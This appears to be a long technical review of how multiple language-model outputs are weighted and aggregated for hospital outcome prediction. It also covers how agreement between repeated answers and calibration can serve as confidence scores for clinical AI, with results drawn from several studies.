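Analysis A has 52% of the total sigmoid weight but 29% of the total perplexity weight. Analysis B has 37% of the sigmoid weight and 53% of the perplexity weight. B's low perplexity could come from stock phrases such as "the patient needs close monitoring", whose words are usually easy for a model to predict. Perplexity measures a model's confidence in the wording, which may have little to do with how confident it is in the medical content.

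IntelliCare then adds up the weighted embeddings, once with each set of weights:

$$z_e = \sum_k \alpha_k V z_k, \qquad z_p = W\sum_k \beta_k z_k$$

$V$ is another adjustable table, while $W$ is a single adjustable number, so training can change the overall weight of the perplexity sum but not the weight of A relative to B within it. If each embedding were a single number for how ill the patient sounds, say 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and $V$ and $W$ were 1, the two sums would be 1.20 and 5.20. A final layer merges the sums into one list, and a classifier takes that list and $h$ as input. Only the weighting, the merging layer and the classifier are trained, using patients whose outcomes are known, and the EHR model is left unchanged.

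### Results on two hospital datasets

Yu and colleagues tested IntelliCare on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, two public datasets of hospital records often used for such predictions. They used 9,582 visits from MIMIC-III and 15,486 from MIMIC-IV, and added IntelliCare to five EHR models. One of these models, *GraphCare*, already uses knowledge from language models, but at the level of codes. It combines this knowledge with biomedical databases to build a network of medical facts for each patient, such as which drug treats which disease.

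The table gives the AUROC, in percent, for predicting whether a patient would die at the next admission. Chance is 50.

| EHR model | MIMIC-III: alone | MIMIC-III: with IntelliCare | MIMIC-IV: alone | MIMIC-IV: with IntelliCare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StageNet | 58.80 | 67.83 | 66.44 | 74.52 |
| ConCare | 59.22 | 67.66 | 69.66 | 77.01 |
| GRASP | 57.29 | 66.88 | 67.67 | 72.80 |
| SAFARI | 59.47 | 69.94 | 66.88 | 77.28 |
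| GraphCare | 63.65 | 68.94 | 72.63 | 76.06 |

GraphCare started highest and gained least on both datasets, which suggests that IntelliCare's analyses partly repeat what code-level knowledge provides. Gains on the other tasks were smaller. AUROC rose by an average of 3.4 points on MIMIC-III and 1.0 on MIMIC-IV for readmission, and by 0.6 and 1.5 points respectively for length of stay.

Of the 80 comparisons in the two main result tables, 77 favoured IntelliCare. Two of the three declines, both small enough to be noise, were in GraphCare's predictions of length of stay on MIMIC-III. Accuracy fell from 40.78% to 40.53%, and kappa, which measures agreement between predicted and actual categories beyond chance, fell from 33.56 to 32.90.

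Even the improved predictions would be hard to use. Precision is the share of flagged patients who do have the outcome, and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is roughly the average precision as the model flags more patients. For deaths on MIMIC-IV, IntelliCare raised ConCare's AUPRC from 6.6% to 8.6%. That is well above the 2.3% expected from flagging patients at random, but at a precision of 8.6%, about 11 of every 12 flagged patients would survive.

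The EHR models may also have been weak because they were trained on too little data. *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026) reports an AUROC of 74.2% for hospital readmission on MIMIC-IV with XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, and 76.5% with a transformer network. IntelliCare's best result for readmission on that dataset was 68.4%. These results are only roughly comparable, because the two studies defined their tasks and selected their patients differently. But outside knowledge should help most when a model is trained on few patients, so IntelliCare's advantage might shrink with a larger dataset.

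### How much the weighting contributes

An ablation study removes one part of a system at a time to find out what each part contributes. Yu and colleagues did this with ConCare on MIMIC-III. The ± figures are standard deviations over three random seeds:

| Version | AUROC for mortality | Share of the gain kept | Kappa for length of stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConCare alone | 59.22 ± 1.23 | 0% | 35.33 ± 1.06 |
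| Cohort statistics without analyses | 59.66 ± 2.41 | 5% | 35.38 ± 0.79 |
| Analyses without risk questions or cohort statistics | 66.07 ± 1.32 | 81% | 36.02 ± 0.99 |
| No cohort statistics | 66.90 ± 0.89 | 91% | 35.81 ± 0.73 |
| No perplexity weights | 67.08 ± 1.21 | 93% | 35.17 ± 0.28 |
| No EHR-model weights | 67.46 ± 0.56 | 98% | 35.33 ± 0.10 |
| Full IntelliCare | 67.66 ± 0.79 | 100% | 36.68 ± 0.17 |

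For mortality, removing either set of weights lowered the score by 0.6 points or less, which is within the variation between seeds. The test set is also small. It is a tenth of MIMIC-III, about 960 visits with roughly 116 deaths, and by a standard approximation an AUROC based on that many deaths has a standard error of about 3 points. Comparing two versions on the same patients is more precise, but probably not precise enough to detect a difference of 0.2 points.

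The best evidence for the weighting comes from predicting length of stay. Removing either set of weights lowered kappa by about 1.4 points, which is more than it varied between seeds. It also left ConCare no better than it was without any analyses, which is strange because it means neither set of weights helped without the other.

The table does not include a plain average of the eight analyses, which would be the most informative comparison. The closest version drops the EHR-model weights but still weights by perplexity. If the perplexities of a patient's eight analyses lie between 1.3 and 1.4, their weights range only from 3.8 to 3.0, so the result is close to a plain average. This version kept 98% of the gain in mortality prediction, so a plain average would probably do about as well on that task.

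Most of the gain remained even when Llama only summarised the patient's condition, without assessing any risk. This may be because the summary translates codes into the kind of language an embedding model was trained on. ConCare had to learn from several thousand visits that cirrhosis and fluid retention often go together, while the embedding model had presumably learned this from its training text. If so, an embedding of the bare list of diagnoses and drugs might work nearly as well as eight analyses, but Yu and colleagues did not test this.

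They also repeated the ablation with SAFARI, but that half of the table contains apparent errors. One row appears twice, once where another version's results should be, and six standard deviations in the cohort-only row are identical to those in one of ConCare's rows. The ConCare results are safer to rely on.

In a separate test, Yu and colleagues varied the number of analyses from zero to eight. Predictions improved with each addition, but much less after the third. This is expected from the averaging formula in the previous section when runs on the same patient make similar errors. Replacing Llama with Mistral-7B-Instruct reduced the gains in mortality prediction on MIMIC-III (from an average of 9.4 points to 6.9 across the four models tested) but left those on MIMIC-IV about the same.

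### Whether the predictions became more stable

The title of the 2024 paper describes the knowledge as "variance-controlled", but Yu and colleagues did not measure how much the analyses varied or how much the weighting reduced that variation. They cite smaller standard deviations between seeds, such as a fall from 2.17 to 0.44 for StageNet's mortality predictions on MIMIC-III. Those figures are for the AUROC on the whole test set, so they don't show whether a particular patient's predicted risk would change if Llama wrote eight new analyses. The title of their 2025 journal version omits "variance-controlled".

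A stable AUROC can hide unstable predictions for individual patients. *Analyzing the Role of Model Uncertainty for Electronic Health Records* (2019) compared EHR models that differed only because of randomness in training. The models were well calibrated and had nearly identical overall scores, but their predicted probabilities for some patients varied widely. Researchers can check for part of this problem by repeating only the language model's step. *GLoC-EHR* (2026), which has a language model write its reasoning before predicting an outcome, reports the standard deviation of its scores over five sampled chains of reasoning. Reporting the spread for each patient would be even more useful.

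### Truth or conformity

IntelliCare's sigmoid weights are based on the assumption that an analysis is more likely to be accurate if it fits the EHR model's representation of the patient. Yu and colleagues state this assumption but don't test it. It is reasonable when an analysis contradicts the record, for example by describing a patient with nine serious diagnoses as healthy. But the analyses are meant to add information that the EHR model lacks, and an analysis that does so may fit poorly.

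Yu and colleagues simplified the data by replacing individual drug codes with broader groups, one of which contains warfarin, heparin and apixaban. An EHR model working from those groups can't distinguish between these blood thinners. Suppose seven analyses of the woman on warfarin who leaves hospital with co-trimoxazole discuss her heart, and one includes a warning that the antibiotic will strengthen her warfarin. Nothing in her embedding specifically supports the warning. Its unusual wording may also raise the perplexity, so both weights could count against the most useful analysis.

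Training provides some protection because it adjusts $Q$ and $K$ to fit actual outcomes, so the match score is not a fixed measure of similarity. IntelliCare could learn to favour analyses that mention drug interactions if these interactions predicted readmission. However, it would need enough such patients to learn from, and the training data contain few examples of rare dangers. Doctors could test whether the weights reflect accuracy by grading the analyses without seeing the weights. If the weights do reflect accuracy, accurate analyses should receive more weight even for patients about whom the EHR model is wrong.

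Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EviCare*, reversed the direction of influence. Instead of using an EHR model to judge finished analyses, they put its predictions into the prompt. The task was to predict the diagnoses at a patient's next visit, and the hardest part was new diagnoses, which the patient had never had before. Language models tend to repeat old ones. The score is the number of correct new diagnoses among the model's top ten, divided by the number of actual new diagnoses or by ten, whichever is smaller. On MIMIC-III, with 5% of the training data, the results were:

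| Method | Score for new diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 2.8% |
| BoxLM, an EHR model, alone | 16.5% |
| Qwen3-8B with BoxLM's list of candidates | 12.1% |
| The same, with the patient's history ranked by relevance | 14.3% |
| The same, with links between diagnoses that often occur together | 24.4% |

With only the candidate list, Qwen did worse than the EHR model that had supplied the list. The large improvement came from the links between diagnoses, which Zhang and colleagues obtained by counting how many patients in the training data had both. Voting over several chains of reasoning helped much less, scoring 4.2% compared with 3.2% for a single chain. Both scores are surprisingly low, because Zhang and colleagues state that both methods used the candidate list, with which Qwen otherwise reached 12.1%.

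In one example, EviCare correctly predicted essential hypertension in a patient with a history of acute pancreatitis, but its explanation was wrong. It attributed the high blood pressure to inflammation from the pancreatitis. Essential hypertension is high blood pressure with no identifiable cause, so the explanation contradicts the diagnosis. The link was a statistical association, and the language model generated a made-up mechanism to fit it. Agreement with an EHR model can improve predictions without making the explanations more accurate.

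### Embeddings instead of written analyses

Another way to deal with inconsistent text is to use embeddings instead of generated text. *Multi-Ontology Integration with Dual-Axis Propagation for Medical Concept Representation* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called LINKO. It sends a description of each medical code to OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which returns an embedding. For diabetes with poor circulation, for example, the description gives the code's number and name, the broader categories it belongs to and the prediction task. Because LINKO doesn't sample text, it has no differing analyses to reconcile.

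LINKO uses these embeddings only as a starting point. It connects each code to its broader categories and to the diagnoses, drugs and procedures that often occur with it, and training then adjusts the embeddings along these connections. The table gives the AUPRC for predicting the diagnoses at the next visit:

| Version | MIMIC-III | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Full LINKO | 31.79 | 32.38 |
| Description limited to the type and number of the code | 31.15 | 31.96 |
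| Random numbers instead of language-model embeddings | 30.38 | 30.86 |
| No connections between codes that occur together | 29.41 | 30.10 |
| Language-model embeddings that training can't adjust | 25.75 | 22.13 |

The language model contributed about 1.5 points. The connections between codes contributed more, as they did in EviCare. LINKO did much worse when training could not adjust the embeddings than when they started as random numbers. A language model's general medical associations evidently need a good deal of correction from hospital data before they are useful for this task.

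LINKO's knowledge is about medical codes, so it can't cover a particular patient's combination of drugs, as an analysis of that patient can. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues argue that using embeddings reduces the risk from misleading text. But an embedding can also contain a false association, and a doctor can't find the mistake by reading it.

Other researchers have kept the text but do not weight several versions of it. *RASPER* (2026) trains a language model to summarise a patient's notes, using feedback from the outcome-prediction model so that the summary keeps the information that helps prediction. *RePrompT* (2026) feeds an EHR model's embeddings directly into a language model. *DearLLM*, which shares an author with IntelliCare, still uses perplexity, but to measure how strongly two features of a patient are related. Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of IntelliCare's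 weighting with a newer model.

### From ranking patients to estimating risk

IntelliCare reports no measure of calibration in its main results or appendix, so the risks it predicts could be far off even though it ranks patients better. According to *CURA* (2026), the vast majority of studies that predict risk with clinical language models likewise focus on discrimination and give little attention to calibration.

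Results from newer models show why both discrimination and calibration need measuring. *TRIAGE* (2026) trained a language model to predict outcomes from irregular series of measurements, such as blood pressure and laboratory values. After training on worked examples, the model had an average AUPRC of 55.3 and an expected calibration error of 0.180. Further training with reinforcement learning, in which the model receives rewards for good predictions, raised the AUPRC by only 2.1 points but cut the calibration error to 0.038. Reporting only discrimination would have missed most of the improvement. A newer general model also does not necessarily predict better from hospital data. In *TRIAGE*, GPT-5.1 without special training had a lower AUPRC than GRU-D, an older specialised network, by 7 points on one dataset and 47 on another.

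Averaging can improve calibration if it is applied to the predictions. Suppose five networks estimate a patient's risk as 95%, 90%, 85%, 30% and 20%. Most of them are very confident, but the average is 64%, which better reflects how uncertain the case is. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Clinical Tasks with (Large) Language Models*, tested this on records from Stanford. They used one pretrained model to turn each patient's codes into an embedding, then trained five small networks to make predictions from it. The networks differed in their random starting points and settings. Averaging them lowered the expected calibration error on all ten tasks, including these:

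| Task | One network | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| Stay longer than seven days | 0.258 | 0.166 |
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.053 | 0.043 |
| Low blood sugar | 0.273 | 0.136 |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 0.115 | 0.091 |
| Low platelet count | 0.486 | 0.018 |

The last result is misleading. The single network's other scores on that task are almost exactly those of a model that gives every patient a 50% risk, so the network had probably learned nothing. The same is true of the test for high potassium. On the remaining eight tasks, averaging reduced the calibration error by 4% to 50%.

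IntelliCare could similarly make a separate prediction from each of its eight analyses and average the eight risks. It currently merges the analyses before predicting, so a doctor sees one number whether or not the analyses agree. Separate predictions would reveal any disagreement, but they might improve calibration less than Chen and colleagues' networks did, because eight analyses from one model probably share many errors.

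Chen and colleagues also tested language models, asking GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each question five times and using the spread of the answers to predict which ones were wrong. On nine of the ten tasks, pooling both models' answers identified errors better than using either model's answers alone. For stays longer than seven days, the AUROC for identifying errors was 0.84 with pooled answers and no better than chance with either model alone. The clinical predictions themselves remained poor. The pooled answers scored 0.55 on the length-of-stay task, close to chance, so the method would mainly have helped a hospital identify which predictions to disregard.

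## Agreement between answers as a measure of confidence

When a doctor asks a model the same question ten times and takes the most common answer, the number of matching answers gives a rough idea of how far to trust it. Nine matching answers out of ten look more reassuring than four. Researchers have built several confidence scores on this idea and tested how well they separate correct answers from wrong ones.

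### Vote share and entropy

The simplest score is the vote share, the fraction of runs that gave the most common answer. Suppose a model answers a question with five options, A to E, five times. The sets of answers AAABB and AAABC both have a vote share of 60%, even though the other two answers match in AAABB and differ in AAABC.

Entropy takes every answer into account. If option $i$ gets a share $p_i$ of the runs, the entropy is

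$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

It is 0 when all the runs agree. With $k$ options it can rise to $\log_2 k$, which means that the answers are spread evenly over all of them. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* turns this into a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means complete agreement:

$$R = 1 - \frac{H}{\log_2 k}$$

For AAABB, the entropy is 0.6 × 0.737 + 0.4 × 1.322 = 0.97. Dividing this by $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ and subtracting the result from 1 gives 0.58.

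| Answers | Vote share | Entropy | Entropy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAAA | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| AAABB | 60% | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| AAABC | 60% | 1.37 | 0.41 |
| ABCDE | 20% | 2.32 | 0 |

AAABB scores higher than AAABC because its answers fall on fewer options, but whether it deserves more confidence is debatable. Option A leads by one vote in AAABB and by two in AAABC, so a few more runs are more likely to change the top answer in AAABB. The gap between the top two answers is a better guide than entropy to whether more runs would change the result, though entropy better reflects how many diagnoses remain plausible.

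### Semantic entropy

Measuring agreement between free-text answers requires grouping them by meaning first, as voting does. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, then calculates the entropy of the groups. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, the model gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, in some runs and KRAS G12D in others. These answers belong in different groups even though they differ by only one letter.

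Farquhar and colleagues tested Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models, all now superseded, on five sets of questions, one of them from the life sciences. With ten answers per question, semantic entropy identified wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy based on the exact wording. A version that only counts the answers in each group performed about as well as one that uses token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change with the random seed, and state that it does not help when a model is consistently wrong.

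Entropy can be a misleading measure of agreement when each run returns a list of diagnoses. The *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (2026) pools all the diagnoses from several runs, calculates the entropy of the pooled groups and flags the case for review if the entropy is high. But if five runs all return the same three diagnoses, each diagnosis makes up a third of the pool, so the entropy is the highest possible for three groups even though the runs agree completely. Comparing whole lists, or only the top diagnosis of each, would avoid this.

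### Asking the model for a percentage

Asking the model how confident it is takes less computation than generating several answers, but in older models the stated confidence was of little use. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On average, the models stated a confidence of 76.1% when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. Qwen2-7B, the least accurate, stated slightly higher confidence when it was wrong.

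Newer models seem better calibrated on exam questions. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked six models 2,000 multiple-choice questions from 20 medical specialties. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 88.6% correctly, with an expected calibration error of 0.060. GPT-5 answered 91.1% correctly, with an error of 0.063.

On the harder ultrasound cases described below, the same two models answered 49% and 67% of the questions correctly on the first attempt, and their calibration errors were 0.340 and 0.176. This is probably because a model that nearly always states high confidence will seem well calibrated on an exam where most of its answers are right, but badly calibrated on one where many are wrong. Such a model's stated confidence also can't be used to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. *Evaluation of multiple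 generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* found essentially no correlation between ChatGPT-5's stated confidence and its accuracy (−0.09).

The Top Weighted Score combines agreement with stated confidence. For each option, it multiplies the share of runs that chose it by the average confidence the model stated in those runs. The highest result is the score. If 12 of 20 runs choose A with an average confidence of 80% and 8 choose B with an average of 90%, A gets 0.6 × 80 = 48 and B gets 0.4 × 90 = 36, so the Top Weighted Score is 48.

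### Ninety-four ultrasound cases

The Top Weighted Score comes from *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, published in June 2026. The researchers took 94 five-option multiple-choice quizzes from the website of the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine. They gave four models the images and a line or two about the patient, 20 times per case at a temperature of 1. The website's users, mostly radiologists and trainees, had a median accuracy of 59%.

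| Model | Correct, first answer | Correct, vote over 20 | Time for 20 runs | Tokens for 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70 (74.5%) | 68 (72.3%) | 18 minutes | 178,000 |
| GPT-5 | 63 (67.0%) | 64 (68.1%) | 29 minutes | 128,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46 (48.9%) | 52 (55.3%) | 13 minutes | 110,000 |
| GPT-4o | 41 (43.6%) | 44 (46.8%) | 2 minutes | 87,000 |

Only Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy changed significantly with voting. The times and token counts are averages per case. Each time is the total for all 20 calls, so sending them in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the cost. A single GPT-5 answer took 71 seconds on average.

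For three of the four models, the counts were more useful as a measure of confidence than as a way to improve accuracy. The next table gives the AUROC for separating correct from wrong answers:

| Model | Stated confidence, first answer | Vote share | Entropy score | Top Weighted Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.532 | 0.790 | 0.779 | 0.826 |
| GPT-5 | 0.719 | 0.740 | 0.755 | 0.767 |
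| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.706 | 0.668 | 0.671 | 0.676 |
| GPT-4o | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.576 | 0.629 |

Agreement helped most with Gemini 3 Pro, whose stated confidence on its first answer was barely better than chance. With GPT-4o, neither the vote share nor the entropy score was significantly better than chance. Entropy and vote share performed almost identically, even though only entropy distinguishes AAABB from AAABC.

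The expected calibration errors differed more:

| Model | Stated confidence, first answer | Vote share | Entropy score | Top Weighted Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.208 | 0.168 | 0.119 | 0.122 |
| GPT-5 | 0.176 | 0.206 | 0.140 | 0.098 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.340 | 0.304 | 0.266 | 0.192 |
| GPT-4o | 0.468 | 0.413 | 0.377 | 0.356 |

The researchers conclude that the Top Weighted Score is the most reliable of these measures, but the evidence is thin. They acknowledge that they devised the score after collecting the data and tested it on the same 94 cases. The confidence intervals for the AUROC are about 0.2 wide, so the score's lead of 0.03 over the vote share could easily be due to chance.

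Part of the improvement in calibration probably comes from the scores simply being lower, since these models were overconfident and almost any method that lowered the numbers would have reduced the calibration error. If all 20 runs agree and the model states 85% each time, the vote share is 1.00 and the Top Weighted Score is 0.85. The entropy score is also usually lower than the vote share. With 18 answers for one option and 2 for another, the entropy score is 0.80 and the vote share is 0.90.

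About ten runs per case were enough to stabilize the results, and stopping there would halve the cost. The quizzes gave the models a fixed list of options, which doctors rarely have.

### Agreement between open-ended answers

The main early evidence on open-ended clinical questions dates from spring 2024. Researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3 on exam questions with the answer options removed, on published case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and on cases of their own. Physicians graded the answers. The researchers then compared three measures of confidence: the percentage the model stated, its token probabilities and the agreement among 15 answers.

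Agreement was generally the best of the three, but the result depended on how the researchers measured it. When they used the similarity of embeddings, the AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.79, the highest in the comparison, but nearly all the similarities lay between 0.8 and 1.0, so nobody could read them as probabilities. When GPT-4 counted how many answers matched the most common one, the AUROC was slightly lower, at 0.66 to 0.74, but the share of matching answers was much closer to the actual accuracy. Embeddings are therefore more suitable if the user has reference cases for converting the scores into probabilities, and counting is more suitable otherwise.

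Most scores worked better for diagnosis than for treatment. With GPT-4, the best agreement score had an AUROC of 0.79 for diagnosis and 0.71 for treatment. A patient usually has one correct diagnosis but may have several acceptable treatments, so disagreement about treatment is weaker evidence of an error.

In *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025) used agreement to decide which questions a model should answer. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each of 706 questions about medical images 15 times, then calculated the entropy of the grouped answers using base-10 logarithms. They discarded questions with entropy above 0.3 and, for the rest, kept a separate answer generated at a low temperature.

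| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 706 questions | 51.7% | 54.8% |
| Questions kept | 334 | 499 |
| Accuracy on the questions kept | 76.3% | 68.3% |
| Wrong answers kept | 79 | 158 |
| Correct answers discarded | 110 | 46 |

The abstract gives 63.8% for GPT-4.1's accuracy on the questions kept, but the combined results for the two sets of images give 68.3%, which is consistent with the reported gain of 13.5 points. The last two rows follow from the published percentages.

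A cut-off of 0.3 can keep one question and exclude another whose leading answer has a larger share of the vote. If 9 of 15 answers (60%) name one disease and the other 6 all name a second, the entropy is 0.29 and the cut-off keeps the question. If 12 answers (80%) agree and the other 3 each name a different disease, the entropy is 0.31 and the cut-off excludes it.

Much of the improvement also came from dropping one type of question. In the larger set of 500 images, a quarter of the questions asked what was abnormal, which is where a radiologist would most want help, and GPT-4o answered only 13.6% of those correctly. The other questions asked about the type of scan, the viewing plane or the organ, and it got 70% to 82% of those right. Filtering by entropy removed 114 of the 125 questions about abnormalities and raised accuracy on this set from 59.0% to 79.0%, with 305 questions left. Refusing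 every question about abnormalities would have raised it to 74.1%, with 375 left, and would have required no repeated answers.

At 2025 prices, the method cost $0.72 per question with GPT-4o. Generating the 15 answers cost $0.11, and the rest paid for the model to compare every pair of answers. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran and Baskarakurukkal, 2026) removes these comparisons by grouping answers by their embeddings, and reports only a limited loss of performance on general questions.

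### Consultations in which facts arrive gradually

In a real consultation, a model may have to answer before it has all the details of the case. Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, tested confidence scores under these conditions. They revealed each of 583 cases, drawn from three collections, in six steps, from a single sentence or exchange to the complete case. At every step, Llama-3.1 or GPT-4.1 gave a diagnosis, and the researchers calculated up to 27 confidence scores for each diagnosis, 13 of them based on agreement.

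Agreement was the best score for separating correct from wrong diagnoses on MedQA cases, but the model's stated confidence was better on the two collections of doctor–patient dialogues. *Mind the Gap* (2025) similarly found that no method for estimating confidence succeeded consistently across clinical specialties and types of question.

Ren and colleagues also checked whether average confidence rose with average accuracy as the models received more information. With GPT-4.1, the correlation for stated confidence was at least 0.98 in all three collections. For the vote share, it was 0.83 on MedQA but only 0.11 and 0.36 on the two dialogue collections. Each correlation is calculated from only six points, one per step, so it measures whether confidence follows the amount of information, not whether it identifies the wrong diagnoses.

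Ren and colleagues use the example of a patient who reports only a fever to show the weakness of agreement as a measure of confidence. Flu, a cold and pneumonia are all possible, so confidence should be low. But if flu appears far more often than the other two in a model's training text, the model may answer "flu" in nearly every run.

The MedConf method checks whether there is enough evidence for a diagnosis. After the model proposes a diagnosis, MedConf retrieves medical texts about that disease and has the model list its typical symptoms. The model then marks each symptom as supported, missing or contradicted by what the patient has said, and derives a confidence score from the result. In one example, the model proposes appendicitis for a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever. The fever fits, but several decisive symptoms are missing, so the confidence score is 30 out of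 100.

With Llama-3.1, MedConf's AUROC on one of the dialogue collections was 0.129 above the average of the other 27 methods. This comparison favors MedConf because many of the 27 were weak, but Ren and colleagues report that MedConf also had the best results on the other collections. Unlike agreement, MedConf also shows the doctor what to ask next.

### How often high agreement is wrong

The largest direct test of agreement used general benchmarks, not clinical questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 members of a graduate computing course collected from the GPT-4.1 family. The questions came from AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science questions that Bahuguna used. For each question, Ding compared the majority answer's share of 50 answers with whether it was correct.

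Agreement and accuracy were positively correlated in every comparison, but only weakly to moderately (0.20 to 0.59). GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the GPQA questions, and that answer was wrong on 48% of those questions. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was that consistent on only 62% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. The two models were about equally accurate overall, so GPT-4.1's greater consistency did not mean that it was more accurate.

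A smaller check on 48 questions found a similar pattern in newer models. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a vote share of 80% on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less consistent but slightly more accurate overall, and it was wrong on 20% of the questions where its answers agreed. Some of these errors may lie in the benchmark, since the official answers to a few questions looked doubtful to Ding.

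Part of the agreement came from the order of the options rather than their content. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content in every order on only 56% of 48 questions. Shuffling the options between runs of a multiple-choice question therefore makes the vote share less dependent on their order.

Ding considers agreement more useful for saving computation than for deciding which answers to trust. A rule that stopped sampling once the answers agreed used 60% fewer runs than always using 50 runs, and made no more errors.

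The 48% doesn't carry over to medicine, though the overconfidence may. GPQA is deliberately difficult, and a model that is right on 95% of a clinic's cases can't be wrong on half of its unanimous answers unless few answers are unanimous. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* used clinical problems on which a reflexive answer is wrong. Confidence scores based on agreement and entropy were too high for o1, Gemini and two DeepSeek models, and higher still for smaller models. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that semantic entropy also did poorly, with an AUROC of 0.58, on a general benchmark of common misconceptions, which a model may have learned from its training text.

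Agreement also does not show that the reasoning behind an answer is sound. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) examined six models on clinical decisions and found that more consistent answers tended to come with less faithful stated reasoning (a correlation of −0.47). The suggested explanation is that a model can reach the same answer every time by taking a shortcut.

### Turning agreement into a probability

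A vote share of 80% is not an 80% chance of being right, but a hospital can find out what it does mean by collecting reference cases, for which it knows the correct answer. Suppose it runs a model ten times on each of 500 such cases (all the numbers are invented):

| Runs that agree | Reference cases | Correct | Calibrated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 300 | 270 | 90% |
| 8 or 9 | 100 | 75 | 75% |
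| 6 or 7 | 60 | 33 | 55% |
| 5 or fewer | 40 | 14 | 35% |

When all ten runs agree on a new patient, the software should display 90%, not 100%. The estimates in the lower rows are rough. The bottom row has only 40 cases, so its true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 50%.

Two common methods avoid fixed groups. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to the reference cases. If $s$ is the raw score, the calibrated probability is

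$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are two numbers chosen to fit the data. Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that can rise but never fall as the score increases. It can follow more complicated patterns but needs more cases.

Recalibration can't add information that the score lacks. In *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2026), a model stated a confidence of 93.7% for every patient, while its accuracy was 68.3%. The researchers therefore added information about how the model's reasons differed from those of a conventional prediction model. A simple calibrator using this information cut the calibration error from 0.254 to 0.043, but its AUROC was only 0.551. A more flexible calibrator had a larger calibration error, 0.080, but a higher AUROC, 0.71. A hospital deciding which answers to check would do better with the flexible one.

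### Sending uncertain answers to a clinician

Suppose the hospital now uses the model on 1,000 new cases and the proportions in the table hold. The model is right in 784 cases and wrong in 216. A clinician reviews the answers with low agreement, and the hospital accepts the rest unchecked. Assume for now that the clinician spots every error:

| Answers sent for review | Reviews | Errors caught | Errors missed | Extra reviews (answer was correct) | Error rate among accepted answers |
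|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 216 | 0 | 21.6% |
| 5 or fewer runs agree | 80 | 52 | 164 | 28 | 17.8% |
| 7 or fewer agree | 200 | 106 | 110 | 94 | 13.8% |
| 9 or fewer agree | 400 | 156 | 60 | 244 | 10.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 216 | 0 | 784 | – |

A clinician who reviewed the 200 answers with the least agreement and spotted every error would catch 106, compared with about 43 in 200 answers chosen at random. A clinician who spotted only four errors in five would catch about 85 in the low-agreement answers.

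Each step down the table buys fewer errors per review. The first 80 reviews find an error in every 1.5 answers, the next 120 in every 2.2, and the next 200 in every 4. The last 600, where all ten runs agreed, find one in every 10. This gives a rule for choosing the threshold. If missing an error does as much harm as $L$ unnecessary reviews, an answer with the calibrated probability $p$ deserves a review when

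$$(1-p)L > 1$$

For a question about the wording of a letter, $L$ might be 3, and the hospital would review only answers on which seven or fewer of the ten runs agree. For a decision about a blood thinner, $L$ might be 50, and even unanimous answers would need checking, because each has a 10% chance of being wrong. The ten runs would then save no reviews, though the clinician could still use the level of agreement to decide which answers to review first.

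Boie and colleagues point out the same trade-off for stated confidence. A stricter threshold withholds more correct answers along with the wrong ones, so no single threshold suits every use.

### When the reference cases no longer apply

The calibrated probabilities hold only for the mix of cases, the model and the settings that produced them. When all ten of the model's answers are "flu", that diagnosis may be right 95% of the time for a family doctor's patients in winter. It could be wrong far more often at a specialist hospital, which sees the patients whose illness turned out to be something else.

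A change in writing style can also make confidence scores less reliable. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) studied scores computed from a model's internal state rather than by comparing its answers. When scores trained on textbook-style medical questions were applied to other styles of writing, their AUROC fell by 0.095 on average, with the largest drop on clinical notes.

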